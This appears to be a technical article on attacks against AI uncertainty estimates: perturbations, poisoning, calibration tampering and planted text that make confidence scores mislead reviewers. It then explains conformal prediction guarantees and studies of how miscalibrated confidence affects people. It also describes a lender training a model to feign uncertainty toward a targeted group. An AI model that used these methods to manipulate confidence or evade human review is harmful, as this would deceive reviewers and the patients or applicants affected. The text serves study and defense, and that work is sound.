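# Security of Uncertainty Estimates in High-Stakes AI Decisions

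## Uncertainty estimates in decisions and how they can be manipulated

In Germany's breast-screening programme, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms, nearly all of which show no cancer. From July 2021 to February 2023, radiologists at 12 screening sites could use software that sorts the examinations before they are read. The software scores each examination from 0 to 1 for how suspicious it looks and tags the least suspicious ones "normal". It tagged 56.7% of examinations this way. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues found that radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on an examination with the tag and 67 seconds on one without it (*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, 2025).

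The sorting seems useful. After statistical adjustment, readers with the software found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 for readers without it. Still, radiologists found 20 of the cancers in the software group in examinations tagged normal, because they continued to read those examinations too.

An uncertainty estimate is a model's estimate of how likely its answer is to be wrong. In medicine, driving and lending, people use these estimates to decide which of a model's answers to check. Anyone who wants a bad decision to go through can therefore target the uncertainty estimate as well as the answer.

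### Confidence scores, prediction sets and deferral

A hypothetical model reads chest scans and chooses among three diagnoses: pneumonia, heart failure and pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung). For one patient, it gives them probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. The hospital can pass this result on in three forms.

- A confidence score is the probability the model attaches to its answer. Here the physician sees "pneumonia, 70%".
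- A prediction set is a list of possible answers in place of a single one. If the rule is to keep every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.15, the physician sees "pneumonia or heart failure". Conformal prediction is a method for choosing that cut-off so that the list contains the true answer in a chosen share of cases.
- Deferral means handing the case to a human because the model is too uncertain. If the hospital defers everything below 80%, this scan goes to a physician for a full reading.

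*AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a Dutch study that tested deferral on old screening examinations. The model gave each examination a probability of malignancy and an uncertainty rating. If the uncertainty rating was low, the model's verdict would stand; otherwise, two radiologists would read the images. One 67-year-old woman had an invasive cancer that the model scored at 40, too low for a recall. Her uncertainty rating was 0.86, which would have sent the images to the radiologists. Another examination, with a rating of 0.57, counted as certain. An attacker who lowered the woman's uncertainty rating from 0.86 to 0.57 would have kept her images from the radiologists without changing her malignancy score.

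Whether a confidence score deserves trust is usually a question of calibration. Confidence scores are calibrated when they match how often the answers are right. Collect 100 scans on which the model gave its answer 80%. If 80 of the answers are right, the scores are calibrated at that level; if 60 are right, the model is overconfident by 20 points, and if 95 are right it is underconfident by 15. Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, write the condition as

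P(y = k | p_k(x) = q) = q.

Among the inputs x for which the model gives answer k with confidence q, the true answer y is k in a fraction q of cases.

The usual summary figure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Cases are grouped into bins by confidence, and the ECE is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by the number of cases in the bin. Suppose a model classifies 100 scans. It gives 60 of them a confidence of 90% and gets 54 right, so the gap is zero. It gives the other 40 a confidence of 70% and gets only 20 right, so the gap is 0.20. The ECE is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.08.

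Calibration is a property of groups of cases, and it doesn't ensure that wrong answers get lower scores than right ones. A model that is right 90% of the time and gives every answer 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are useless for choosing which scans to read closely. Rabanser (2025) makes the related point in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* that calibration alone cannot correct ranking errors. An attacker may target either calibration or ranking.

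### Harm without a wrong answer

Suppose the hospital's model classifies 1,000 scans and gets 900 right. It gives 200 scans a confidence below 80%, and those 200 include 80 of the 100 mistakes. Even if physicians review those 200 scans and correct all 80 mistakes, the other 20 remain uncorrected.

Suppose someone raises the model's confidence on those 80 wrong answers and changes nothing else. The physicians no longer see them, so 100 mistakes get through instead of 20. The model's accuracy is unchanged, so a hospital that monitors only accuracy would notice nothing. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) illustrates this weakness with a lender that grants loans only to applicants whom its model confidently expects to repay. An attacker who wants to bankrupt the lender tries to get as many future defaulters as possible above the confidence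 threshold.

An attacker can also overload reviewers by lowering the model's confidence on correct answers. If the attacker does this to 400 answers, the same physicians must review 600 scans instead of 200, with a third of the time for each. They may also conclude that the flag is meaningless and stop acting on it, and then the model's real mistakes go unreviewed too.

*Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, 2023) proposed a taxonomy that divides these attacks into two kinds. An overconfidence attack lowers the reported uncertainty and damages the system's integrity, meaning that the system no longer does what its owners intended. An underconfidence attack raises the reported uncertainty and damages availability, because users can no longer get timely and reliable service. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) applies the same split to models that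 work on networks of linked items.

For the patient with the chest scan, the two attacks might look like this. Pneumonia stays the model's answer in every row.

| | Pneumonia | Heart failure | Embolism | Prediction set | Deferred? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | pneumonia, heart failure | yes |
| Overconfidence attack | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.01 | pneumonia | no |
| Underconfidence attack | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.25 | all three | yes |

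If the patient has heart failure, the overconfidence attack removes the correct diagnosis from the list and keeps the physician from reviewing the case. The underconfidence attack gives the physician a list that doesn't rule out any diagnosis.

It is harder to tell whether an uncertainty estimate is wrong than whether a diagnosis is, because no later test will show that 70% was the correct figure for a particular patient. Ledda and colleagues therefore define the attack statistically, as an attempt to break the expected link between higher uncertainty and a higher chance of error. The harm from changing the confidence of an answer depends on whether the answer is right. Raising confidence in a right answer does little damage, and lowering confidence in a wrong one helps the hospital. The worst attack raises confidence in wrong answers and lowers it in right ones, which requires the attacker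 to know which answers are right.

### Small changes to an input

A model receives a scan as a list of brightness values. An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberate change to these values, computed to have a large effect on the model's output. Its size is limited to ε, which under one standard measure is the most that any pixel may change. On a scale from 0 to 255, ε = 6/255 allows every pixel to become up to six levels brighter or darker, which a radiologist would probably not notice. Other measures limit the combined size of all the changes, so an attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels slightly.

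A simplified model shows how small changes to pixels can greatly change a reported probability. Suppose the model adds up 10,000 pixel values, each with a weight of plus or minus 0.01, to get the log-odds of pneumonia, which is the natural logarithm of the probability of pneumonia divided by the probability of everything else. If the model initially gives a 70% probability of pneumonia, the log-odds are ln(0.70/0.30), or about 0.85. An attacker who knows the weights brightens each pixel with a positive weight by 6/255 and darkens each pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. Each pixel adds only about 0.00024 to the log-odds, but all 10,000 together add 2.35, which raises the log-odds to 3.20 and the probability to 96%. If the attacker instead changes each pixel of the original image by 3/255 in the opposite direction, the probability falls from 70% to 42%.

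Real networks are not simple sums, so the attacker repeatedly computes which way each pixel should move, moves it slightly, and pulls back any pixel that has gone past ε. To keep the predicted diagnosis the same, the attacker also checks it and shrinks the change if it has flipped. Galil and El-Yaniv point out that this takes a smaller change than the classic attack on a classifier, which has to push the input across the boundary between two answers. A confidence attack only has to move the input closer to that boundary or further from it.

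### Where an attacker can intervene

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US standards agency NIST, separates what attackers control from what they know. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including the model's design and training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing and can at most send queries and see the replies. Gray-box attackers fall in between. An attack on an uncertainty estimate can enter at five places, which differ considerably in the control and knowledge they require.

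To manipulate the input, an attacker needs control of the scan somewhere between the scanner and the model, or of the object in front of the camera, for example by putting stickers on a road sign. With white-box knowledge, the attacker can do the computation above directly. Without it, an attacker who can query the model can try small changes and keep those that move the reported confidence in the desired direction, or compute a perturbation on substitute models and hope that it also works on the target model. To choose the harmful direction for each scan, the attacker also needs the true diagnosis, which is a serious obstacle to large-scale attacks. An attacker who doesn't know the diagnosis can still push the confidence for every scan in the same direction.

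Tampering with the training data is called poisoning. The attacker must be able to influence some of the cases the model learns from, for instance by supplying labels or contributing to a public collection. *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (Scholten and Günnemann, 2024) measures the attacker's strength by the number of cases inserted, deleted or relabelled. The finished model does not yet exist, so the attacker benefits from knowing how the developer will train it. Poisoning can also target specific inputs. Obadinma and colleagues describe an earlier attack by Zeng and colleagues that makes a model highly confident around chosen inputs from outside its field, where its confidence should be low.

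*Calibration data* are labelled cases held back from training and used to set thresholds. The maker of the German screening software set the cut-off for "normal" from separate sets of older examinations. Someone able to alter those sets could have changed which examinations were tagged "normal" at every site, without altering the model or any new mammogram. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) considers an attacker who can change at most k of the n calibration cases, each within a size limit. The attacker needs at least a rough idea of how the model scores the cases, because changing a case moves the cut-off only if it changes how that case's score ranks among those near the cut-off.

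*The surrounding context.* A language model often reads web pages, records or retrieved documents before it answers, so anyone who can write text into one of those sources can try to manipulate its uncertainty estimate. This probably requires the least technical knowledge of the five, though the attacker has to guess what the model will read and what someone will ask it. *Too Fast to Doubt? Skipping Reasoning Leaves Jev-like Models Vulnerable* (2026) examines text planted on web pages. An attacker can also change the wording of the question, which *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) studies for models that state their confidence in words or numbers in their replies.

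When a provider manipulates its own model, the attacker knows and controls the whole system. In *Confidential Guardian*, Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) describe a hypothetical lender that wants to deter certain applicants without openly refusing them. It trains its model to report low confidence for that group, then sends the "uncertain" applicants to a review so burdensome that many give up. The training target spreads probability almost evenly across the possible answers but gives the correct one slightly more. With three possible answers and an extra weight of 0.1 on the correct one, that answer gets 0.1 + 0.9/3 = 0.40 and each of the others gets 0.30, so the model can stay accurate while its confidence drops sharply. This is only loosely an attack on "availability", since everyone outside the chosen group gets normal service. It is also hard to detect from outside, because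 institutions have good reasons to withhold a prediction when an input is ambiguous or unlike anything in the training data.

These manipulations are possible, but it is much less clear how often anyone uses them in practice. Vassilev and colleagues note that many input attacks exist only as research demonstrations. They report one related case from the field, involving a commercial detector of phishing web pages that passes the pages it is unsure about to human analysts. Researchers identified 100 adversarial pages among 4,600 of these. The attackers had mostly cropped, masked or blurred images, and none had used optimisation.

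### Attack, honest error and natural change

A confident wrong answer does not prove tampering. A perfectly calibrated model that gives 96% confidence to each of 100 diagnoses will get about four wrong. Ordinary training can also produce poor calibration. Sarah Verboom, a researcher on the Dutch mammography study, says in the RSNA release that deep neural networks "tend to be overconfident in their predictions". The examination with the uncertainty rating of 0.57 was one such failure. It contained a cancer, but the model scored it at 30, and the hybrid rule would have accepted that result as certain. The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues covers only deliberate interference, so it excludes such flaws.

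The data a system encounters in use can also come to differ from the data on which the developer tuned it. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when British screening services ran Google's mammography model at 12 sites, a shift in the data required a new threshold. One common form is label shift, in which diseases look the same as before but their frequencies change. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) treats label shift as a source of misleading confidence separate from attack.

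A change in how common each disease is can make a diagnostic model's probabilities wrong. Suppose a model gives a patient a 70% probability of pneumonia, 20% of heart failure and 10% of an embolism. Among the patients it learned from, 50% had pneumonia, 25% heart failure and 25% an embolism, but among the hospital's current patients the shares are 30%, 35% and 35%. To correct for this, each probability has to be multiplied by the new frequency divided by the old one, which gives 0.70 × 0.6 = 0.42, 0.20 × 1.4 = 0.28 and 0.10 × 1.4 = 0.14. Dividing these by their sum, 0.84, gives 50%, 33% and 17%. The screen still shows 70% for pneumonia, even though nobody has done anything wrong.

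The physician cannot distinguish these causes using the number on the screen, but they call for different remedies. The hospital can estimate the new disease frequencies and correct for them, because the shift follows a pattern and does not change in response to the correction. An attacker does adapt, and detectors that look convincing against a fixed attack often fail once the attacker knows how they work, so a fair test has to include an attacker with that knowledge. Ordinary accuracy and calibration tests can miss an attack because they average over the cases that happen to arrive, while an attacker can change only the scan that matters.

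## How conformal prediction works and what it guarantees

In conformal prediction, the user chooses the coverage, for example 90%, which is the share of cases whose prediction set contains the true answer. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (Bellotti and Zhao, 2025) traces the method to work by Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and their research group in the 1990s. The method works with any model, even a bad one, and needs only one assumption about the data. But the 90% is an average over patients, and a physician could easily think a prediction set guarantees more than it does, even when nobody is attacking the system.

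### From probabilities to a prediction set

Suppose a hospital has a model that classifies a spot on a lung scan as benign, a tumour or an infection. The hospital wants lists of diagnoses that leave out the true one for at most 10% of patients, so it sets the error rate α to 0.1. Its calibration set consists of n labelled scans. The most common form of the method is split conformal prediction, which *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) credits to a 2002 paper by Papadopoulos and colleagues. Split conformal prediction has four steps.

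1. Fix the model. Nobody retrains or adjusts it after this point.
2. For each calibration scan, look up the probability p that the model gave to the true diagnosis, and compute the nonconformity score s = 1 − p. A score near 1 means that the true diagnosis got a very low probability.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the k-th, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up. This score is the threshold.
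4. For a new scan, compute 1 − p for every possible diagnosis and keep each diagnosis whose score is at or below the threshold.

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) uses the same score in its opening example, with about 500 calibration images. Another version, full conformal prediction, doesn't set aside any training data for calibration, but it has to retrain the model for every candidate answer, so it is rarely practical for a large neural network.

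With 19 calibration scans, k = ⌈20 × 0.9⌉ = 18. Suppose the sorted scores are

0.02, 0.04, 0.05, 0.07, 0.09, 0.11, 0.14, 0.17, 0.20, 0.24, 0.28, 0.33, 0.40, 0.45, 0.52, 0.60, 0.69, **0.80**, 0.91.

The 18th smallest score is 0.80, so the hospital keeps every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.20. For a new patient, the model assigns probabilities of 0.62 to benign, 0.25 to tumour and 0.13 to infection. The corresponding scores are 0.38, 0.75 and 0.87. Only the first two are below 0.80, so the physician sees "benign or tumour".

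A lower error rate means longer lists. For the same scan and the same 19 calibration scores, the choice of α has these effects:

| Error rate α | k | Threshold | Lowest probability kept | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 16 | 0.60 | 0.40 | benign |
| 0.10 | 18 | 0.80 | 0.20 | benign, tumour |
| 0.05 | 19 | 0.91 | 0.09 | all three |
| 0.04 | 20 | none | 0 | all three |

In the last row, the threshold should be the 20th smallest of 19 scores, which doesn't exist. By convention the threshold is set to infinity, so every patient's list contains every diagnosis. To get a usable threshold, the hospital needs at least 1/α − 1 calibration cases, which is 9 for 90% coverage and 99 for 99% coverage.

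### Why the guarantee holds

The proof relies on counting. To the 19 calibration scores, we add a twentieth, the still unknown score of the new patient's true diagnosis. We assume for now that no two scores are equal.

The list contains the true diagnosis exactly when the twentieth score is at or below the 18th smallest calibration score. If it is, at most 17 calibration scores are smaller, so it is among the 18 smallest of all 20. If it is above that threshold, at least 18 calibration scores are smaller, so it ranks 19th or 20th. Coverage is therefore the probability that the twentieth score is among the 18 smallest, which is 18/20, or exactly 90%, if all 20 ranks are equally likely.

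In general the probability is k/(n + 1). Rounding up adds less than 1 to the numerator, so

1 − α ≤ P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1),

where X is the new scan, Y its true diagnosis and C(X) the prediction set. With 20 calibration scans, k is 19 and coverage is 19/21, or 90.5%. With 500 it is 451/501, or 90.02%.

Only the upper bound assumes there are no ties. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) accounts for ties by adding the probability of a tie to that bound. If a model gave each of the three diagnoses a probability of one third on every scan, every score would tie, all three diagnoses would be on every list, and coverage would be 100%.

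The "+ 1" in the formula for k accounts for the new patient. Without it, a hospital with 20 calibration scans would take the 18th smallest score, because 90% of the calibration scores are at or below it. The new score would then be among the 18 smallest of all 21 scores with a probability of only 18/21, or 85.7%.

### Where the proof uses exchangeability

The counting argument relies on the new score being equally likely to have any rank. This follows from exchangeability, the assumption that reordering the calibration cases and the new case does not change their joint probability. The last case is then no more likely than any other to have the highest score. Independent draws from one population are exchangeable. So are scans that the hospital picks at random from a fixed archive without replacement, although those draws are not independent.

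The proof doesn't require the model to be accurate, but the model must treat calibration cases and new cases alike. If the calibration scans had been in the training data, the model would probably give their true diagnoses unusually high probabilities. The threshold would then be too low, and the lists would omit the true diagnosis too often. Model selection can cause the same problem less visibly. In an exercise, Angelopoulos and colleagues describe someone who calibrates two models and then uses whichever had the lower error on the calibration cases. The guarantee no longer applies, because that person used the calibration data to choose the scores. Bellotti and Zhao add that coding errors can invalidate the guarantee, and recommend checking coverage on real data.

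Exchangeability also fails if the new patients come from a different population, and the change in coverage depends on how different they are. It fails too if an attacker alters the new scan but not the calibration scans. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) notes that such attacks often greatly reduce coverage.

### An average over patients

The inequality above describes marginal coverage, in which the probability is taken over all the patients who might arrive. Conditional coverage is the stronger property that

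P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α for every possible scan x.

It is easy to confuse the two. Bellotti and Zhao say that a prediction set of two diseases at the 95% level means "the disease is either B or D with 95% probability". The theorem does not prove this for a particular patient.

The gap remains even if the model's probabilities are exactly right. The patient with benign 0.62, tumour 0.25 and infection 0.13 gets the list "benign or tumour", which has an 87% chance of containing the correct diagnosis. Another patient's scan might give benign 0.64, tumour 0.19 and infection 0.17. Only benign passes the 0.20 cut-off, so the physician sees a single diagnosis with a 36% chance of being wrong. Patients with easy scans, whose lists are almost never wrong, raise the average coverage to 90%.

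Coverage can fail for whole groups in the same way. Barber and colleagues give the example of a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25. If 10% of the hospital's patients are under 25, their lists could all omit the true diagnosis and overall coverage could still be 90%, provided that everyone else's lists all included it. Likewise, if 10% of patients have a tumour, the hospital could reach 90% coverage without ever listing "tumour" for a patient who has one.

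A physician is most likely to rely on a list with a single diagnosis, but the guarantee does not cover those lists separately. Suppose that out of 1,000 patients, 300 get all three possible diagnoses, 200 get two and 500 get one. A list of all three can't be wrong, so if 100 lists omit the correct diagnosis, all 100 are shorter lists. If 20 of those 100 have two diagnoses and 80 have one, the single diagnoses are right for 420 of 500 patients, or 84%. *Selecting informative conformal prediction sets with false coverage rate control* (2024) treats the rate of errors among selected sets, called the false coverage rate, as a separate quantity to control. Ordinary conformal sets control this rate when the user keeps every set. A hospital that acts on single diagnoses and defers the rest is selecting sets, so it would need a further guarantee.

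The method also doesn't guarantee short lists. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that it reaches its coverage even if the scores are random noise. With three diagnoses and α = 0.1, each diagnosis would then be on the list 90% of the time, whatever the scan showed, and the average list would have 2.7 entries. Even a good model can produce an empty list. If its threshold were 0.45, a diagnosis would need a probability of at least 0.55 to be listed, so a scan with probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 would have no diagnoses on its list.

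### Coverage from one calibration set

The 90% is also an average over calibration sets. A hospital usually calibrates once and uses the same threshold for every later patient. The coverage from that threshold is fixed, but the hospital doesn't know what it is. If the calibration scans happen to be easy, the threshold will be too low, and coverage across later patients will be below 90%.

Angelopoulos and colleagues derive how much this realised coverage varies when the cases are independent draws from one population. Each calibration score corresponds to the share of the population with a score no higher than it. If there are no ties, these shares are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The chosen threshold is the k-th smallest of the n calibration scores, so its coverage is the k-th smallest share, which follows the distribution Beta(k, n + 1 − k).

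| Calibration cases | k | Realised coverage | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 18 | Beta(18, 2) | 90% | 6.5 points |
| 99 | 90 | Beta(90, 10) | 90% | 3.0 points |
| 999 | 900 | Beta(900, 100) | 90% | 0.9 points |

With 19 scans, the hospital has a 42% chance of coverage below 90% and an 8% chance of coverage below 80%. To be more certain, it can use a higher threshold. But even if it uses the highest of the 19 scores, the probability that coverage is below 90% is still 0.9¹⁹, or 13.5%. To bring that probability under 5%, the hospital would need 29 calibration scans and would have to use the highest of their scores as the threshold.

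These figures hold only if the cases are independent; exchangeability alone is not enough. Without independence, even a very large calibration set may give a threshold whose coverage is far from 90%.

Because all patients share one threshold, errors also tend to cluster. Paulo C. Marques F. (2023), in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, derives the probability distribution of how many of the next m prediction sets will contain the true answer. With 19 calibration scans, the chance that the next ten prediction sets all contain the true answer is 42%. It would be 35% if each had an independent 90% chance. The probability is higher because some calibration sets happen to give a high threshold, which makes long error-free runs more likely. Others give a low threshold and lead to more errors, which balances this out on average.

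### The limit on conditional coverage

More calibration data reduces the variation between calibration sets, but it doesn't guarantee coverage for each patient, known as conditional coverage. Barber and colleagues cite earlier proofs, by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman, that no useful method can guarantee conditional coverage without further assumptions about the data.

A short version of the proof, from Angelopoulos and colleagues, starts with any scan x and any diagnosis, however absurd, such as an infection on a scan that plainly shows a tumour. It then considers a second population that is the same as the real one, except that one patient in a billion has exactly scan x and an infection. If the method has 90% coverage for scan x in every population, it must list "infection" for x at least 90% of the time in the second population. But the chance that 19 calibration scans from that population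 include one of the extra patients is at most 19 in a billion. The calibration data therefore almost always look the same in both populations, so the method must also list "infection" for x at least about 90% of the time in the real one. The same argument works however rare the extra patients are, so the true figure must be at least 90%.

The argument applies to every diagnosis, so the average list must have at least 2.7 entries. The hospital could do equally well without a model by printing all three diagnoses for a random 90% of patients and a blank list for the rest. But the proof requires that the exact input practically never recurs, which is true of scans but not of a record that contains only a patient's sex and age band.

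Barber and colleagues investigated whether it is possible to achieve a weaker goal, coverage of at least 1 − α in every group that makes up at least a share δ of the population. A crude way to do this is to run an ordinary method at the stricter level 1 − αδ. With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, that means 99% coverage overall. At most 1% of all patients then get a wrong list, and even if they all belong to the same tenth of the population, that tenth still has 90% coverage. However, this method makes the lists much longer for everyone.

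Their main theorem is that no method can do substantially better. It concerns numerical predictions, such as a change in blood pressure, where the prediction set is an interval and its size is its length. Let L(1 − t) be the shortest average length that gives marginal coverage 1 − t when one knows the true distribution of the data. If the inputs are continuous, any method with the weaker guarantee has an expected length of at least

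min over c between 0 and 1 of [(1 − α)/(1 − cα)] × L(1 − cαδ).

Setting c = 1 gives L(1 − αδ), the length the crude fix would have if we knew the distribution. A smaller c corresponds to using an even stricter interval but giving some randomly chosen patients no interval.

Suppose the outcome is a function of the patient's data plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. Someone who knew the function could predict its value plus or minus 1.96 and get 95% coverage for every patient, with an interval 3.92 wide. With α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the theorem's lower bound on width is 5.61, which is 43% wider. The extra width is unavoidable even on such well-behaved data, because the method's guarantee must also hold for every other distribution.

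A guarantee for all large groups is difficult because the groups can be arbitrary. A scan is detailed enough to identify a patient, so one could use scans alone to define a large group made up almost entirely of patients with surprising outcomes. The guarantee would have to include this group, even though nobody at the hospital would ask for coverage in it.

The theorem limits what anyone can prove without assumptions, but a method can still perform well for most groups in a particular hospital. Later work therefore adds assumptions or weakens the goal. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) reviews a method by Zhang and Candès that assumes the scores come from a mixture of distributions.

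### Separate thresholds for chosen groups

If the hospital names the groups in advance, it can have a guarantee for each one. Mondrian conformal prediction divides the cases into non-overlapping groups and calculates a separate threshold for each, using only the calibration cases in that group. The same counting argument as before proves the guarantee, because cases within a group are still exchangeable.

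Suppose the model is less reliable for patients under 40, and their threshold is 0.90, compared with 0.70 for older patients. The model assigns a scan probabilities of 0.62 for benign, 0.25 for tumour and 0.13 for infection. If the patient is under 40, the physician sees all three diagnoses, since each has a probability of at least 0.10. If the patient is older, the cut-off is 0.30 and the physician sees only "benign".

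The groups can also be the diagnoses. To decide whether "tumour" goes on the list, the hospital compares the score for "tumour" only with the scores of calibration patients who had tumours. If the model tends to give real tumours low probabilities, the tumour threshold might be 0.92, and the list would include "tumour" whenever its probability was at least 0.08. At least 90% of patients with a tumour would then get a list that includes it. For a hospital worried about missed cancers, this is probably more useful than 90% coverage over all patients.

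Each group needs enough calibration cases of its own. If the 19 scans consist of 14 from older patients and 5 from younger ones, the older group's threshold is the highest of its 14 scores. The younger group's threshold would be its sixth-lowest score, but it has only five, so every younger patient gets all three diagnoses. The guarantee holds for them, but the lists are useless. Coverage within a group is also still an average, so it could be 90% for patients under 40 but far lower for the smokers among them.

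Barber and colleagues extend the idea to overlapping groups. They compute a threshold for every sufficiently large group that includes the patient, and use the highest. How well this works depends on how flexible the collection of groups is, which they measure by its VC dimension. This is the largest number of points that the groups can divide up in every possible way. If the dimension is small relative to the amount of data, the intervals can be close to the best possible of their kind. If it is at least 2n + 2, where n is here the total number of training and calibration cases, a guarantee for exchangeable data can do no better than the crude fix.

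Grouping patients by the similarity of their scans can easily exceed that threshold. Suppose each group contains all the scans within some distance of a central scan, measured over 10,000 pixel values. Such groups have a VC dimension of 10,001, so with fewer than 5,000 labelled scans the hospital would gain nothing over the crude fix.

### Adaptive scores: APS and RAPS

The choice of score also affects how evenly coverage is spread. Angelopoulos and Bates note that the score 1 − p gives the smallest sets on average, but its sets tend to cover hard groups too rarely and easy ones too often. *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage* (Romano, Sesia and Candès, 2020) attributes this to using the same probability cut-off for easy and hard cases, and proposes a different score, which later became known as adaptive prediction sets (APS).

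APS ranks the answers from most to least probable and adds up their probabilities. The score of an answer y is

s(x, y) = (total probability of the answers ranked above y) + u × p(y),

where u is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn anew for each case. Calibration then works exactly as before, and so does the guarantee.

For the scan with benign 0.64, tumour 0.19 and infection 0.17, the fixed cut-off gave a single diagnosis with a 64% chance of being right. If the model's probabilities are exactly right and the calibration set is large, the APS threshold will be close to 0.90. The score for benign is at most 0.64 and the score for tumour at most 0.83, so both are always on the list. The score for infection is 0.83 + 0.17u, so infection is on the list when u is at most 0.41, which happens 41% of the time. Coverage for this patient is therefore 0.64 + 0.19 + 0.41 × 0.17 = 0.90.

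Real models' probabilities are not exactly right, so APS only approximates this. Romano and colleagues tested it on simulated data with ten classes and estimated coverage in the part of the data where it was worst. The fixed cut-off fell well short of the 90% target there, even with the true probabilities. APS reached the target with the true probabilities, came very close with probabilities from a support vector classifier, and was slightly below with those from a random forest. Its sets were slightly larger than those from the fixed cut-off.

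With hundreds of possible answers, APS sets can become very large. A model's probabilities for unlikely answers are mostly noise, so the true answer is sometimes far down the ranking, and the threshold has to be high enough to include it. In *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2020) introduce regularized adaptive prediction sets (RAPS), which add a penalty of λ × (rank − k_reg) for answers ranked below position k_reg. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the average set at 90% coverage shrank from 19 answers with APS to 2 with RAPS.

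The penalty doesn't affect marginal coverage, because the calibration scores include it too. But it would prevent RAPS from giving each patient exactly 90% coverage even if the model's probabilities were perfect. However, sets of two answers are much easier to use than sets of 19. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues chose RAPS for the sets they showed to people in a randomised trial (*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, 2024).

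## What misleading confidence and prediction sets do to human decisions

A false confidence score harms a patient only if someone acts on it. A physician who sees "pneumonia, 96%" can still look at the scan and disagree. The experiments below measured how often people correct a misleading estimate. Most participants were paid volunteers working online, and the tasks were easy to score, such as labelling photographs. None of the experiments tested physicians with real patients.

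### Confidence that is too high or too low

In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked 126 people whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Participants answered, saw the AI's answer with a confidence score, and then gave a final answer. The "AI" was a script that was right on 70% of the photographs. Its average confidence was a calibrated 70% for a third of the participants, and 60% or 80% for the others. Without help, people got about 65% right.

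After ten practice photographs, each participant labelled 30 more without learning which answers were correct. With the calibrated AI, participants' accuracy rose by 11.9 percentage points from their first answer to their final one. It rose by 7.2 points with the overconfident AI and 6.5 points with the underconfident AI. The AI's accuracy was the same in all three groups, so shifting its stated confidence by ten points reduced the benefit by about 40% or more.

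Li and colleagues distinguish two kinds of mistake. Misuse, or switching to a wrong AI answer, rose from 28% with calibrated confidence to 41% with the overconfident AI. Disuse, or failing to switch to a correct AI answer, rose from 73% to 83% with the underconfident AI. The disuse figures are high because they include photographs on which the participant already agreed with the AI.

The AI was right on 21 of the 30 photographs, so a disuse rate of 73% means that the average participant switched to a right answer on 27% of 21 photographs, or 5.7. The accuracy gain was 11.9% of 30, or 3.6 photographs. If people changed their answers only to adopt the AI's, they must also have switched from a right answer to a wrong one on 2.1 photographs, the difference between 5.7 and 3.6. The same arithmetic gives the rest of this table, which includes a second experiment in which participants received a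 warning.

| AI's confidence | Warning and feedback? | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Accuracy gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | no | 5.7 | 2.1 | 11.9 points |
| Overconfident | no | 5.6 | 3.5 | 7.2 points |
| Underconfident | no | 3.5 | 1.5 | 6.5 points |
| Calibrated | yes | 5.7 | 2.0 | 12.5 points |
| Overconfident | yes | 4.1 | 1.7 | 8.0 points |
| Underconfident | yes | 4.1 | 2.0 | 7.0 points |

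Overconfidence made people follow the AI more often, but they corrected no more of their own mistakes. The extra switching only changed right answers to wrong ones. Underconfidence led people to change slightly fewer right answers to wrong ones, but they left many more of their mistakes uncorrected.

After the practice round, only 26% of participants with the overconfident AI and 29% of those with the underconfident one identified the miscalibration. Most thought the AI's confidence was about right, and their trust in the AI did not differ significantly from that of the group with the calibrated AI. This is not surprising, since nobody had told them which answers were correct. Physicians are often in the same position, because they may learn the true diagnosis weeks later or never.

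### Why a warning did not help

In the second experiment, Li and colleagues recruited another 126 people and told them before the practice round whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. The participants were also told after each practice photograph whether their answer was right, and at the end they were told how accurate the AI had been. About three quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now correctly identified the problem.

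Their final answers were hardly better. With the overconfident AI, people who saw the warning changed fewer right answers to wrong ones, 1.7 instead of 3.5, but they also corrected fewer of their own mistakes, 4.1 instead of 5.6. These effects nearly cancelled out. Accuracy rose by 8.0 points with the warning and 7.2 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With the underconfident AI, the warning had no significant effect on anything people did.

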